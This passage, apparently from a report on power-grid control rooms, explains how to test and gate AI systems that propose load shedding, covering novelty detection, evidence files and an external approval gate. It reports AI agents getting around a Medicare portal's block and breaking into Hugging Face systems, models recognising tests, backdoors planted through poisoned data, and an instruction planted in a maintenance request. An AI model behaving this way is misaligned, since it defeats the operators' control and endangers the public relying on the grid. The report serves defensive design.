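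An outage on a known grid may be less serious than a move to a new grid. The system in *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) solved 74 of 90 problems on grids new to all its parts, and 150 of 160 on grids that one part had already seen. With one element out of service it still solved 74 of the 90, and with two out it solved 73. On a grid with 2,000 connection points, however, the outages changed which problems it failed, while the number of failures hardly changed. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) is stricter, counting a network as unfamiliar if the line that is out differs from those out in the training data.

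An operator could reasonably let the AI system act without new approval in any single outage that the assessors have tested, and require approval again when engineers add a substation or a new line.

How long an action can go unused before it needs approval again is a matter of judgement. If demands for load shedding arrive at random at an average of one a year, about 37 per cent of the gaps between them will exceed twelve months. A twelve-month limit would therefore repeatedly reinstate the approval requirement. That may be right for such a dangerous action, but the operator should realise that it comes close to requiring approval permanently.

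### Management of change

Chemical plants have faced the same problem for decades. US safety law requires them to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. The US Department of Energy's handbook *Management of Change* (2004) quotes the rule, which exempts only "replacements in kind". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) defines these as replacements that satisfy the design specification. A plant can swap a worn valve for another of the same specification without a review, but it has to review a switch to a different type.

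A parallel environmental rule, which CustomsMobile's *Management of change* reproduces, lists five points to consider before any change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures that must change with it, the time it needs and who has to authorise it. J. J. Keller's *Management of change* adds the requirement to inform and train affected workers before the process restarts.

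Most of this also applies to a control room. For instance, if engineers alter a prompt for one storm, they should record when they will restore the old one. Control room staff should also know about the change before the system next acts.

The exemption for replacements in kind carries over less well to AI systems. A specification can cover nearly everything that matters about a valve, but nobody can write one that fixes how an AI system will act in every emergency. A retrained model may meet the same accuracy target as its predecessor and still disconnect a different district. A replacement in kind should therefore mean a near-exact copy, such as the same model file on an identical server. If a supplier hosts the model, the operator also needs a contract that forbids unannounced updates.

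A change in personnel can also create a first use. According to *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a guide from the law firm Fisher Phillips, plants may have to review staffing or budget changes that affect safety. If a control room loses the operators who used to correct an AI system's inputs, the system's good record could become misleading.

### Detecting novelty while the system runs

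Management of change works only if someone knows they are making a change. A heatwave changes operating conditions without anyone filing a form, so software also has to check the conditions each time the AI system proposes an action.

The simplest check compares current readings with fixed limits from the operating envelope. If the assessors covered temperatures up to 35 degrees and no more than one line out of service, the system needs human approval at 36 degrees or when a second line fails. Operators can understand this check and test it in advance. But it misses new combinations of readings that are each within their limits, such as moderate heat with low wind and an unusual power flow from abroad. It also misses changes in anything that nobody thought to measure.

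Another method treats all the readings together as a point and measures its distance from past points. This can catch unusual combinations of readings. But Zhang notes that with many measurements, most points end up at similar distances from one another. An attacker can also mislead a neural network with small changes that stay close to familiar data. Distance is also a poor measure of harm, because a strange pattern of demand may be easy to handle, while a small shift near a line's limit may be dangerous.

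Disagreement between models is a more direct sign that the system lacks experience. Engineers train several models on the same task and compare their answers, which tend to differ where the training data didn't determine the answer. Zhang tested this method on a simulated low-voltage grid. When set to catch 95 per cent of unusual conditions, it raised false alarms in 6 to 8 per cent of ordinary ones. Scores based on distance or density had about the same error rates.

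Disagreement among the models was much better than distance or density at ranking the unusual conditions by how badly the controller performed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, disagreement scored 0.61 for lost performance and 0.46 for breaches of operating limits. Distance and density scored slightly below 0 for lost performance and at most 0.11 for breaches. Disagreement does not reveal a mistake that all the models share, which is likely when they learned from the same incomplete history.

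Herd and colleagues' method keeps a separate performance estimate for each situation. It measures whether the system works in a situation, which matters more than whether the situation is unusual. It also shows how little evidence supports each estimate. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the software missed it. A simple count would put the detection rate at zero, but the method estimated 33 per cent with very high uncertainty. The method can't separate situations that nobody has defined, and it needs someone to establish afterwards whether each action was right. If load shedding were needed only once a year in mild weather and once a year in severe weather, the estimates would stay close to the initial guess for a long time.

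### False alarms and missed novelty

Suppose that one of the 12 demands each year is novel and the other 11 are familiar. The safety claim doesn't cover the novel one, so a cautious assessor would assume the worst case, a failure probability of 1 in 10. Requiring approval for that demand then prevents 0.1 × 0.7 × $50 million, or $3.5 million, of expected loss at a cost of $0.3 million. Failing to flag it as novel gives up the net benefit of $3.2 million, while flagging a familiar demand by mistake wastes about $0.3 million.

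The table compares three settings of a detector. The middle row has error rates similar to those in Zhang's simulation, and the other two are invented.

| Novel demands caught | Familiar demands flagged | False alarms a year | Missed novel demands a year | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 2.2 | 0.01 | $0.66m | $0.03m | $0.69m |
| 95% | 6% | 0.66 | 0.05 | $0.20m | $0.16m | $0.36m |
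| 80% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.2 | $0.03m | $0.64m | $0.67m |

Any of these settings is much better than having no detector. Letting every demand through would forgo $3.2 million a year, and requiring approval for every demand would waste $3.3 million.

The operator can't find the best setting by watching how the detector performs, because the detector would meet only about five novel demands in five years. A detector that catches 95 per cent of novel demands would have a 77 per cent chance of catching all five, but one that catches only 80 per cent would still have a 33 per cent chance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at least 95 per cent, the detector would have to catch 59 novel demands in a row, which would take about 59 years. Someone would also have to notice every miss, and nobody has much reason to look back at a novel condition the detector overlooked if the AI system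 happened to act correctly.

Engineers have to set the threshold using recorded and simulated data, then resist moving it after each surprise. Ordinary recordings are plentiful, so false alarms are fairly easy to measure. Misses have to be estimated from simulated emergencies, which can include only what somebody imagined. Zhang also had to set a separate threshold for each trained model because the models' raw scores weren't comparable, so an operator who retrains the models must also recalibrate the detector.

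The choice of threshold can make a large difference. When Zhang set it to miss 10 per cent of the harmful cases used for calibration, the controller handed over to conventional optimisation in 76 per cent of test episodes. This removed 94 per cent of the excess cost from breached limits in the critical cases. Setting the threshold to miss 20 per cent of harmful cases lowered the handover rate to 62 per cent and the reduction in excess cost to 88 per cent.

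When the evidence is this weak, the relative costs of a miss and a false alarm are a better guide. In the grid example, a miss costs almost eleven times as much, so approval is worthwhile whenever the chance that conditions are novel is above about 9 per cent.

### Fixed rules and risk scores

An operator can set a fixed rule for when approval is required, such as "load shedding in a heatwave needs approval". It can also require approval when a risk score exceeds some value, and calculate that score from how new the conditions are, how much could be lost and how hard the action is to reverse.

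Fixed rules need no data. Staff can learn them, an auditor can check that the control room followed them, and a supplier can't weaken them by retraining a model. But they are crude. Under a rule that starts at 35 degrees, a day at 34.9 counts as ordinary, and no list of rules covers every case.

A score can pick up unusual combinations and rise gradually as conditions get worse. But someone has to choose its weights and threshold, and a dozen demands a year are too few to tell whether they chose well. When several factors are added together, a low value for one can also cancel a high value for another. For example, a system that has never shed load might do so without approval on a hot day, because the day resembles many past hot days and the novelty score is therefore low.

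Fixed rules and a score work well together if the score can only add approval requirements, not remove them. The rules require approval for every listed change and every use class in which the system hasn't yet acted. The score catches some of the cases the rules leave out. If it misses one, the control room is no worse off than with rules alone. A false alarm causes a delay and perhaps a wrong refusal.

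### The system's own confidence

Many AI systems can report how confident they are in a proposal. Zhou and colleagues list low confidence, irreversible operations and sensitive data among the signals that can make a software agent stop and ask for a person. Low confidence is easy to obtain as a signal, and an operator has good reason to review a proposal when the system reports low confidence about which district to disconnect.

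High confidence is much weaker evidence. The system derives its confidence from the same training as its proposed action, so a gap in that training can produce a wrong action with high confidence. Zhang warns that neural networks in unfamiliar conditions can take "confident yet suboptimal or unsafe actions". An attack could have the same effect. Sharma and Pursiainen describe how an attacker who tampers with training data can make a model appear to work normally until a hidden trigger activates, and such a model's confidence might well be normal too.

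The control room also couldn't check the system's confidence figure against experience, because 12 demands a year are too few to distinguish a system that is right 99 per cent of the time from one that is right 95 per cent. So low confidence should be able to trigger a requirement for human approval, but high confidence shouldn't be able to waive it.

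## Gathering evidence before asking for approval

When a line overloads, the approver has minutes to decide, which is too little time to find out how reliable an AI system is, so the operator has to gather that evidence beforehand, separately for each use class. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine national cyber and security agencies, sets out the order of testing. Testers begin on purpose-built test equipment, where they can repeat crude tests quickly. They then move to more realistic systems that are still not in service, some of which include real hardware. They let the AI system into the working control room for further tests only after these stages.

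### Replay of past events

In a replay, engineers feed the AI system the recorded measurements from a past power line overload, stop when the operators had to act, and note what the system proposes. They then calculate whether the proposal would have relieved the line. Real recordings contain late, missing and noisy readings, so a system that can't cope with them fails during the replay, where its mistakes do no damage.

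Grid records contain few of the events that matter. At 12 demands a year, ten years of records contain about 120 overloads, and only about ten of those called for shedding load in a heatwave or storm. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, list this scarcity among the main obstacles to machine learning on the grid, where most data come from normal operation and a very small share from large disturbances.

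A recording also shows only what followed the operators' action. If they shed load in one district and the AI system would have chosen another, nobody knows for certain how the AI system's choice would have turned out. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem in self-driving cars. If the software brakes and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it, and the result depends on their model.

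Scoring the system by how often it agrees with human operators rewards it for copying their past mistakes as well as their good decisions. If the system scores much better on events from before its training ended than on later ones, it may have learned the answers during training. The operator should therefore withhold some recordings from the supplier for testing.

### Simulation

A simulator calculates power flows from a mathematical model of the grid. Engineers can use it to create thousands of overloads, including some that have never happened, and follow the consequences of each proposal. Load shedding comes up about twice a year in the example, so a simulator is the only way to test it many times.

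But a simulator can't produce a failure that its model leaves out. Cassiadoro and colleagues explain that the industry typically uses two models of the same grid, one for real-time work that includes the switches inside substations and one for planning studies that doesn't. After the 2011 outage in Arizona and Southern California, investigators found that the differences could lead to conflicting results. In a European case, a connection inside a substation opened and split the substation in two. Several lines overloaded, and within 20 seconds the grid had broken into two islands. This was a known way for the grid to fail, but the studies missed it because their model had no switches. An AI system could have passed every test on that model without being tested on this event.

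Engineers should test the simulator before they use it to test the AI system. If the simulator can't reproduce the flows from a recorded disturbance, its other results are doubtful. It is also a bad sign if the AI system does well in the simulator it trained on but clearly worse in one that somebody else built.

### Hardware in the loop

A command passes through communication links, controllers and circuit breakers before it has any effect. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect some of this equipment to a simulator that runs in real time. The AI system sends a command, a real controller carries it out, and the simulator calculates how the grid would respond and sends back new readings. The test can reveal faults that could lead to a wrong action even when the AI system's decision was correct, such as a command arriving too late, the controller reading it in the wrong units, or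 the AI system repeating it because it received no confirmation.

The test adds little evidence about whether the system chooses the right district, since the grid is still simulated. It is also slow, because an overload that lasts 20 minutes takes 20 minutes to test. A 40-hour week allows at most 120 such runs on one set of equipment.

Laboratory test results are misleading if the equipment works better there than in the field. If commands always arrive within a tenth of a second in the laboratory, but substation logs show that some take several seconds, engineers need to add those delays and rerun the tests.

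### Shadow operation

During shadow operation, the AI system can only make proposals. Engineers learn whether the live data arrive in time, whether the system copes with the grid as it is now, and how often it proposes an action when none is needed. Cassiadoro and colleagues suggest a similar trial for an AI tool that checks the effects of losing equipment. The tool would run alongside the traditional one so that engineers could compare the results.

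Events that require the AI system to act are as rare in shadow operation as in service, so a year of shadow operation may well include no severe weather that requires load shedding. The grid also responds to the operators' actions rather than the AI system's proposals. Once the operators have shed load, the AI system's next proposal addresses a situation that its own choice might never have produced. Its first proposal in each event is therefore better evidence than the later ones.

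A long record without mistakes may reflect little more than a calm season. Salako and Muhammad show this with a calculation in which the assessor isn't sure that successive outcomes are independent. As the run of successes gets longer, the confidence that a cautious assessor can justify rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because unreliable software can also go a long time without failing if conditions stay easy. A control room should therefore count the separate storms and heatwaves its record covers, as well as the hours.

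Operators shouldn't see the system's proposals during this stage. If they do, and they start to agree with the system more often, they may just be following it.

### Deliberate attempts to make the system fail

Testers can also try to make the system fail, which AI developers call red-teaming. They give it false sensor readings, cut off its data halfway through an overload, or use a search program to find the simulated overload it handles worst. They can do this at any stage before the system controls live equipment. It is often the quickest way to find faults that don't appear in any recording.

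Adversarial testing can't measure how often the system would fail in service. Testers choose the hardest cases they can find, so even if the system fails in 30 of 100 attempts, its probability of failure on an ordinary demand may still be tiny. An unsuccessful search doesn't show that there are no faults either, since the testers may have run out of time or ideas. If a new team with other methods finds a serious fault in its first week, the earlier search was probably too narrow.

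Repairs can also cause new faults. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high. Engineers add a rule against such shutdowns, and the rule then blocks a shutdown that is necessary because equipment has failed. After each repair, engineers should repeat the earlier tests as well as the one the system failed.

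### Discounting test results

A test is evidence about service only to the extent that a fault which would matter in service would also show up in the test. Suppose a neighbouring utility lends the operator recordings of 30 overloads, and the AI system handles all of them correctly. If they were just like the operator's own demands, this would lower the assessors' upper limit on the failure probability from 2 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. But the neighbour has different substations. If d is the chance that the difference makes the recordings worthless as evidence, the limit becomes

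(1 − d) × 0.3% + d × 2%

The next table shows the effect on the value of a gate, which costs $0.3 million each time.

| Chance that the tests are worthless | Limit on failure probability | Gate saves on the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% | $0.11m |
| 10% | 0.47% | $0.16m |
| 25% | 0.73% | $0.25m |
| 50% | 1.15% | $0.40m |
| 100% | 2.00% | $0.70m |

The gate would be a waste of money if the 30 successes were taken at face value, but it is worth its cost if the chance that they are worthless (d) exceeds about one in three. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because they would all have the same weakness. If d is 25 per cent, even a million successes would lower the limit only to 0.5 per cent. In the example, the assessors decide that the neighbour's substations are too different and leave the limit at 2 per cent.

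Missing detail in the records can also make results look too good. Salako and Muhammad studied this mathematically, using illustrative values rather than field data. Their example is software that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor starts 90 per cent confident that the software fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and requires 95 per cent confidence that it meets a somewhat looser limit.

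Whether the records distinguish the two kinds of failure matters only once the software fails. Suppose it fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the records don't show which kind of failure it was, about 10 billion more correct decisions appear to be enough to restore the assessor's confidence. If they do, a cautious assessor needs about 10 trillion, because a failure that good software would almost never produce is strong evidence that this software isn't good. An assessor who can't rule out that good software would never fail in that way could not regain confidence after any number of correct decisions.

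The numbers don't apply to a control room, where 900 billion demands would take 75 billion years. The calculation also depends on somebody judging every outcome correctly, which is hard after a blackout. But the lesson about records still applies, because a system can shed load needlessly, fail to shed it in time or choose the wrong district, and engineers couldn't tell which had happened from a log entry that read only "load shedding failed". Recording the kind of failure takes almost no extra work if engineers decide to do it before the tests begin.

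### Other operators' AI systems

An AI system may pass every test when tested alone and still cause problems when it runs alongside other AI systems. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND simulations in which a grid's performance declined as more of its operators used AI.

The operators in the simulated grid are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to serve. Each tries to do well for itself, and all of them lose if production and consumption don't match. They revise their choices one at a time, usually picking a good option but occasionally a bad one. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each type and ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

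The model contained no actual AI system and represented "AI" as one of four advantages. Operators with AI could act more often, lose their communications less often, pick the best option more reliably, or choose from every possible action while the others could only make small adjustments. Only the wider choice of actions caused the decline. As more operators had it, the grid reached its best performance sooner, but more runs then fell to a much worse level.

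RAND's public summary attributes this partly to confusion among operators without AI, but the working paper gives a simpler explanation. An operator who can choose any option sometimes makes a large mistake, and neighbours who can only make small adjustments can't compensate for it. When Tapia and colleagues limited the operators with AI to small adjustments too, performance was stable but stayed below the best level.

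This evidence is suggestive at most. The working paper has not had formal peer review, the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the published model they started from, and their version can't represent overloaded lines or spreading blackouts. Nor does the paper reliably establish how many AI users it takes for trouble to begin. But it gives an operator a reason to repeat the simulated overloads with neighbours whose automated systems respond, and to limit the size of the AI system's early actions.

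### AI systems that can recognise a test

Some language models can tell a test from real use. If such a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will be too favourable. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in nine leading models, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which builds on their work, reports scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with tools.

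A model can hold information about whether a prompt is a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal signals of six models could separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 for every model. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess one leading model because the model remarked so often that it might be in a test.

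Several reports from 2026 describe test awareness in the Claude models of the AI company Anthropic. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites one evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. It calls the rates for Claude Mythos 5 significant and adds that the model doesn't always put its awareness into words. According to hugobowne's second-hand summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, in *Evaluation Awareness*, internal signals alone suggested awareness in 6.5 per cent of the model's turns, while the model mentioned it in only 1.1 per cent.

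There is less evidence that test awareness changes what the models do. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8, although it considers the trend worth watching. When researchers suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, while most other results hardly changed, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. None of these measurements comes from a control room, so an operator can't use them to decide how much to discount the results of a load-shedding test.

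The problem concerns grid tools built on language models, which could detect from invented station names or unusually tidy data that they are in a test. One such tool is eGridGPT, a chatbot for control room staff described in NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes another, a pilot at California's grid operator for processing requests for planned maintenance. Search programs like GridOptions, demand forecasts, and small neural networks that receive only voltages and power flows don't have this problem. They may also perform differently in a simulator, but only because the numbers differ.

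Shadow operation is probably the best test for a language model, since the data and instructions can be the same as in service. But a model that orders load shedding and sees no change in the readings could work out that its commands have no effect, which is another reason to rely mainly on its first proposal.

### Testing or formal guarantees

Dalrymple argues that testing can never be enough for critical infrastructure, mainly because tests cover only a tiny fraction of what could happen. Engineers might test an AI system on equipment failures in many kinds of weather, for instance, and miss the case where a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. He is arguing for his own approach, since he runs a £59 million programme on mathematically guaranteed AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

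A grid with 1,000 lines and other elements has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million possible groups of three, and differences in weather add more cases. Conservative Bayesian inference can put a limit on failures in untested cases, but only if the tested cases resemble those the system meets in service.

In his alternative, experts first write safety requirements, such as a minimum grid voltage, as equations. The AI system must then supply a proof that its actions will meet those requirements under every condition the mathematical model allows. A separate program checks the proof before anyone puts the system into service. Afterwards, operators monitor the grid to check that it still matches the model.

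Dalrymple acknowledges that the guarantee holds only within the model. Before the European substation failure, for example, a proof based on a model without switches could have been valid, and the grid would still have broken apart. Some requirements are also hard to write as equations. For example, which district can best go without power depends on who lives there and whether the hospital's generator works. Dalrymple wrote in June 2025 that significant work remained before such systems could run critical infrastructure, including on the mathematical languages for the proofs.

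An operator can use both proofs and tests, since a proof can cover millions of combinations that nobody could test, and tests can show where the model is wrong. For now, it seems reasonable to ask for proof that the system will stay within narrow limits, such as never disconnecting more than 20 megawatts or any circuit on a protected list. Testing and the approver's judgment should then determine whether it chooses well within those limits.

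### The evidence file

The operator should put the results in one file that assessors and approvers can both use. The entries below are invented and continue the grid example.

The file opens with a specific claim, because "the system is safe" is too vague to check. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes restricting safety claims when behaviour in tests and in service may differ. In the example, the claim is that one named version of the system has a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 100,000 when it reroutes power or sheds up to 20 megawatts on this grid. Next to the claim, the file gives the assessors' confidence in it, 80 per cent, and the highest probability of failure they can't rule out, 1 in 10.

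The operating envelope comes next and covers temperatures from −10 to 40 degrees, no more than two lines out of service, sensor readings less than ten seconds old, and neighbouring operators who still work by hand.

The results below are grouped by use class because a single total would hide how little evidence there is about load shedding. The table shows the number of overloads the final version has encountered.

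| Use class | Replay | Simulation | Hardware in the loop | One year in shadow | Wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute, all other lines in service | 70 | 4,000 | 40 | 7 | 0 |
| Reroute, another line already out | 30 | 4,000 | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Shed load, mild weather | 10 | 2,000 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Shed load, heatwave or storm | 10 | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

These results can't establish the claim by themselves. A system that failed once in 10,000 demands, ten times as often as claimed, would still have a 30 per cent chance of passing all 12,000 simulations. The assessors also have to base their confidence on the system's design and the supplier's record with similar systems. They still can't rule out 1 in 10, because the simulator might leave out something that would make the system fail.

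Known failures need their own list, including those engineers have repaired. Each entry gives the version, the conditions, the kind of failure, any repair and the tests engineers repeated afterwards. In the example, an earlier version shed load needlessly when a sensor froze, until engineers fixed it. Testers also found that two false flow readings could make the system choose the wrong district. Nobody has repaired that fault, so the envelope excludes any overload in which the flow readings contradict each other.

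The last part lists the remaining doubts. The system has never faced a live demand for load shedding in severe weather, even in shadow operation. No test included neighbours with their own AI systems, and the 30 borrowed overloads were given no weight. If a language model drafts the proposals, the file should also record whether the model showed signs of recognising the tests. For each doubt, the file should include how an approver could tell that it applies to the overload on the screen, for example from a storm warning or a notice that a neighbouring control room has switched to automatic operation.

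## Building the gate into the control system

The evidence file helps an approver judge a proposal. The operator also needs a block between the AI system and the circuit breakers to keep the system from acting before the approver decides.

An invented case shows how the block works. At 14:00 on a hot July afternoon, with one power line already out of service, another is carrying 115 per cent of its limit. It can carry this load for about 30 minutes before protective equipment disconnects it. Rerouting power can't relieve the line, so the AI system, which has never shed load in a heatwave, proposes to disconnect customers using 18 megawatts in one district.

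### From proposal to log

The AI system submits a form that lists the breakers to open, the megawatts to disconnect, the expected flow on the line afterwards and the latest time at which the action would still help. The gate, rather than the AI system, later builds the command from these fields, so the AI system can't describe one action to the approver and carry out another.

A separate program works out the use class from the breakers and the current grid readings, and ignores any label the AI system supplies. If the AI system chose the label, it could file load shedding under "relieve an overload", a class in which it has a long record of rerouting power. A proposal that fits no class counts as a first use.

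The gate then stores the proposal, numbered 212, with a snapshot of the grid, numbered 4471. The snapshot includes flows, switch positions, temperatures and the age of each reading. Without it, nobody could tell later whether the grid had changed between the approval and the command.

Next, a conventional power-flow program calculates what would happen if those breakers opened. It checks that the overloaded line would fall below its limit and that no other line would rise above its own. It also rejects any proposal to disconnect more than 20 megawatts or a circuit on the protected list. These checks stop physical mistakes that a hurried person could miss, and the approver can't override a rejection. The program should use a different grid model from the AI system's and, where possible, different sensors, or one error could affect both.

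The proposal reaches the approver at 14:02. The approver considers what the program can't calculate, such as whether a hospital's generator is under repair, and can approve the proposal, refuse it or ask for a smaller action. A changed proposal goes through the checks again, because someone editing in a hurry could name the wrong breaker.

Approval creates a signed digital permission, and the gate sends nothing without it. The permission covers proposal 212 only, works once and expires after three minutes. It also lapses if a switch changes position or the flows move by more than a few per cent. Without these restrictions, the AI system could use the same approval an hour later to shed load again. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources on how software agents get authority to act and recommend similar limits.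 They warn against approving a whole tool or account before work begins, when nobody knows what the agent will do with it.

Just before sending the command, the gate compares the grid with snapshot 4471 again. It opens only the named breakers. If confirmation is slow, the gate blocks the AI system from resending the command, so that a delayed message doesn't cause a second disconnection.

The gate then compares the result with the prediction. The flow should fall from 115 to about 96 per cent of the line's limit within a minute. If it doesn't, a breaker may have stuck or the grid model may be wrong, so the gate blocks further actions by the AI system and alerts the operator. Without the block, the AI system might respond to its first mistake by making another.

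The gate logs every step in a store that the AI system can't alter, so engineers can find out which step failed. Surapani and colleagues list what such a log needs, including the task, the inputs and outputs, the authority in force and the result of each check. CISA adds that the AI system should appear under its own identity, distinct from those of people and other machines. If it shared an operator's account, engineers couldn't tell from the log whether a person or the AI system had opened a breaker.

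### Why the block must sit outside the AI system

The operator could instead, at much lower cost, instruct the AI system to ask before it sheds load. Surapani and colleagues argue that neither instructions nor safety training can be relied on to block unauthorised actions. Both make such actions less frequent, but neither guarantees that the system will obey or leaves a record that anyone checked. Training also rewards a measurable proxy for what the designers want, so the system's objective may differ from what the operator has authorised.

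Instructions can also come from the wrong person. A language model that reads maintenance requests might receive one that tells it to open a breaker. If the model follows that instruction using an account that can operate the breaker, the substation will accept the command because it cannot detect that the instruction came from a stranger's text. With a gate, the model can only submit a proposal to open it.

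The AI system's account should therefore only be able to read measurements and submit proposals. Only the gate should hold the credentials for sending commands to substations. CISA recommends going further and sending data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no permanent connection into the control network. Substations also have interlocks, which prevent an operation unless certain conditions hold. For example, an interlock can keep staff from earthing a live line. Interlocks work whatever the gate or the AI system does, and the AI system should not be able to change their settings.

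Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place the block. A control close to the model has information about the model's task but is easier to bypass, while a control close to the equipment is harder to bypass but has less information about a command's purpose. They recommend several layers. In the grid example, the gate has access to the proposal and the use class, while the substation only has to check that a command carries a valid permission. Both checks are necessary because a command that bypasses the gate still has to pass the substation's check.

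*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with some of these features, built for scientific computing. Its AI agents run under the identity and credentials of the scientist using them, so they can't exceed that person's rights, and the scientist can be asked to approve actions that change anything. The published evidence is observational and comes from case studies in which the controls worked as designed. A control room shouldn't run an AI system under an operator's identity, because the operator may have the right to disconnect a whole region, and the AI system would then have it too.

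### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked the agent from certain information, and that the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. The government called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said its models "took actions we did not intend".

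Neither OpenAI's intentions nor the portal's refusal restrained the agent. The portal's failure is the more useful lesson for a control room, because its block was outside the AI and still failed. A gate works only if the AI has no other route to the breakers. Before the AI system goes into service, testers should look for routes around the gate, including maintenance connections and the supplier's remote access.

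Notification was also slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September. The agency's security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government said in November it would make AI companies report such incidents.

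In July, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity by agents, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. An internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission a month before the alert.

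The alert let the agents continue unless someone intervened. A gate blocks the action until someone approves it, so the action stays blocked if a person misjudges or misses a warning.

Both incidents involved agents with general computer skills, and neither involved a power grid. A program that only searches through switching arrangements won't look for a way around a refusal, but it still needs an external block because a configuration error or an attacker could give it access it shouldn't have.

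### When nobody answers

Blocking an action is safe only if the grid can run without it until a person decides. In the example, the overloaded line will disconnect at about 14:30 if nobody acts, and neighbouring lines may then overload too. Suppose that 3 in 10 such overloads lead to a $50 million outage if nobody acts. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of $15 million, compared with at most $1 million for letting the AI system act without approval.

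A gate that holds the action when the approver doesn't answer can be worse than no gate. When the approver answers promptly, the average cost per demand is about $0.64 million. If more than about 1 request in 40 goes unanswered and the gate holds the action each time, the average rises above $1 million.

CISA asks for a mechanism that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. Engineers can set the deadline for that handover by working backwards from the moment the line disconnects. If the line will disconnect at 14:30, an operator needs 12 minutes to find and carry out a remedy by hand, and the control room wants 2 minutes in reserve, the handover has to happen by 14:16. An approver who receives the request at 14:02 then has 14 minutes to answer. The operator should start preparing the manual remedy at 14:02 as well, in case the approver refuses or doesn't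 answer.

Some overloads leave too little time for the approver to decide and for staff then to carry out a careful manual remedy. For these cases, the operator could approve one small action in advance, such as a single switching step that moves part of the current to another line and that staff can reverse within a minute. In the table below, a wrong step of this kind costs $5 million, and a correct one gives the operator time to do the rest properly. An operator with enough time makes a mistake in 5 per cent of cases, and a rushed one in 10 per cent.

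| What happens if nobody answers | Expected cost if the AI system fails 2% of the time | Expected cost if it fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $15.0m | $15.0m |
| Operator takes over with enough time | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Operator takes over in a rush | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| Small approved step, then operator with enough time | $2.6m | $3.0m |
| AI system carries out its whole proposal | $1.0m | $5.0m |

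If the approver doesn't respond and the AI system has a 2 per cent failure rate, letting it carry out its whole proposal has the lowest expected loss. But silence would then count as approval, and the approver could only override the system. Silence is also most likely in a severe storm, when the approver is dealing with dozens of alarms and the conditions are most likely to be new to the system. If its failure rate in those conditions is 10 per cent, the whole proposal has the same expected loss as handing over to a rushed operator, and the small step has a lower expected loss than either. So it makes sense to hand over to an operator early where time allows, and to use the small step where it doesn't.

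Holding is the right default when waiting is harmless, as with a switching action that would only save money. The operator should choose the default for each use class before the AI system goes into service, and test it in exercises with an approver who deliberately doesn't answer.

### Approving a rule for actions that take seconds

Suppose instead that if one line failed, its neighbour would overload so badly that protective equipment would disconnect that neighbour within ten seconds. Nobody can read a proposal in that time. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

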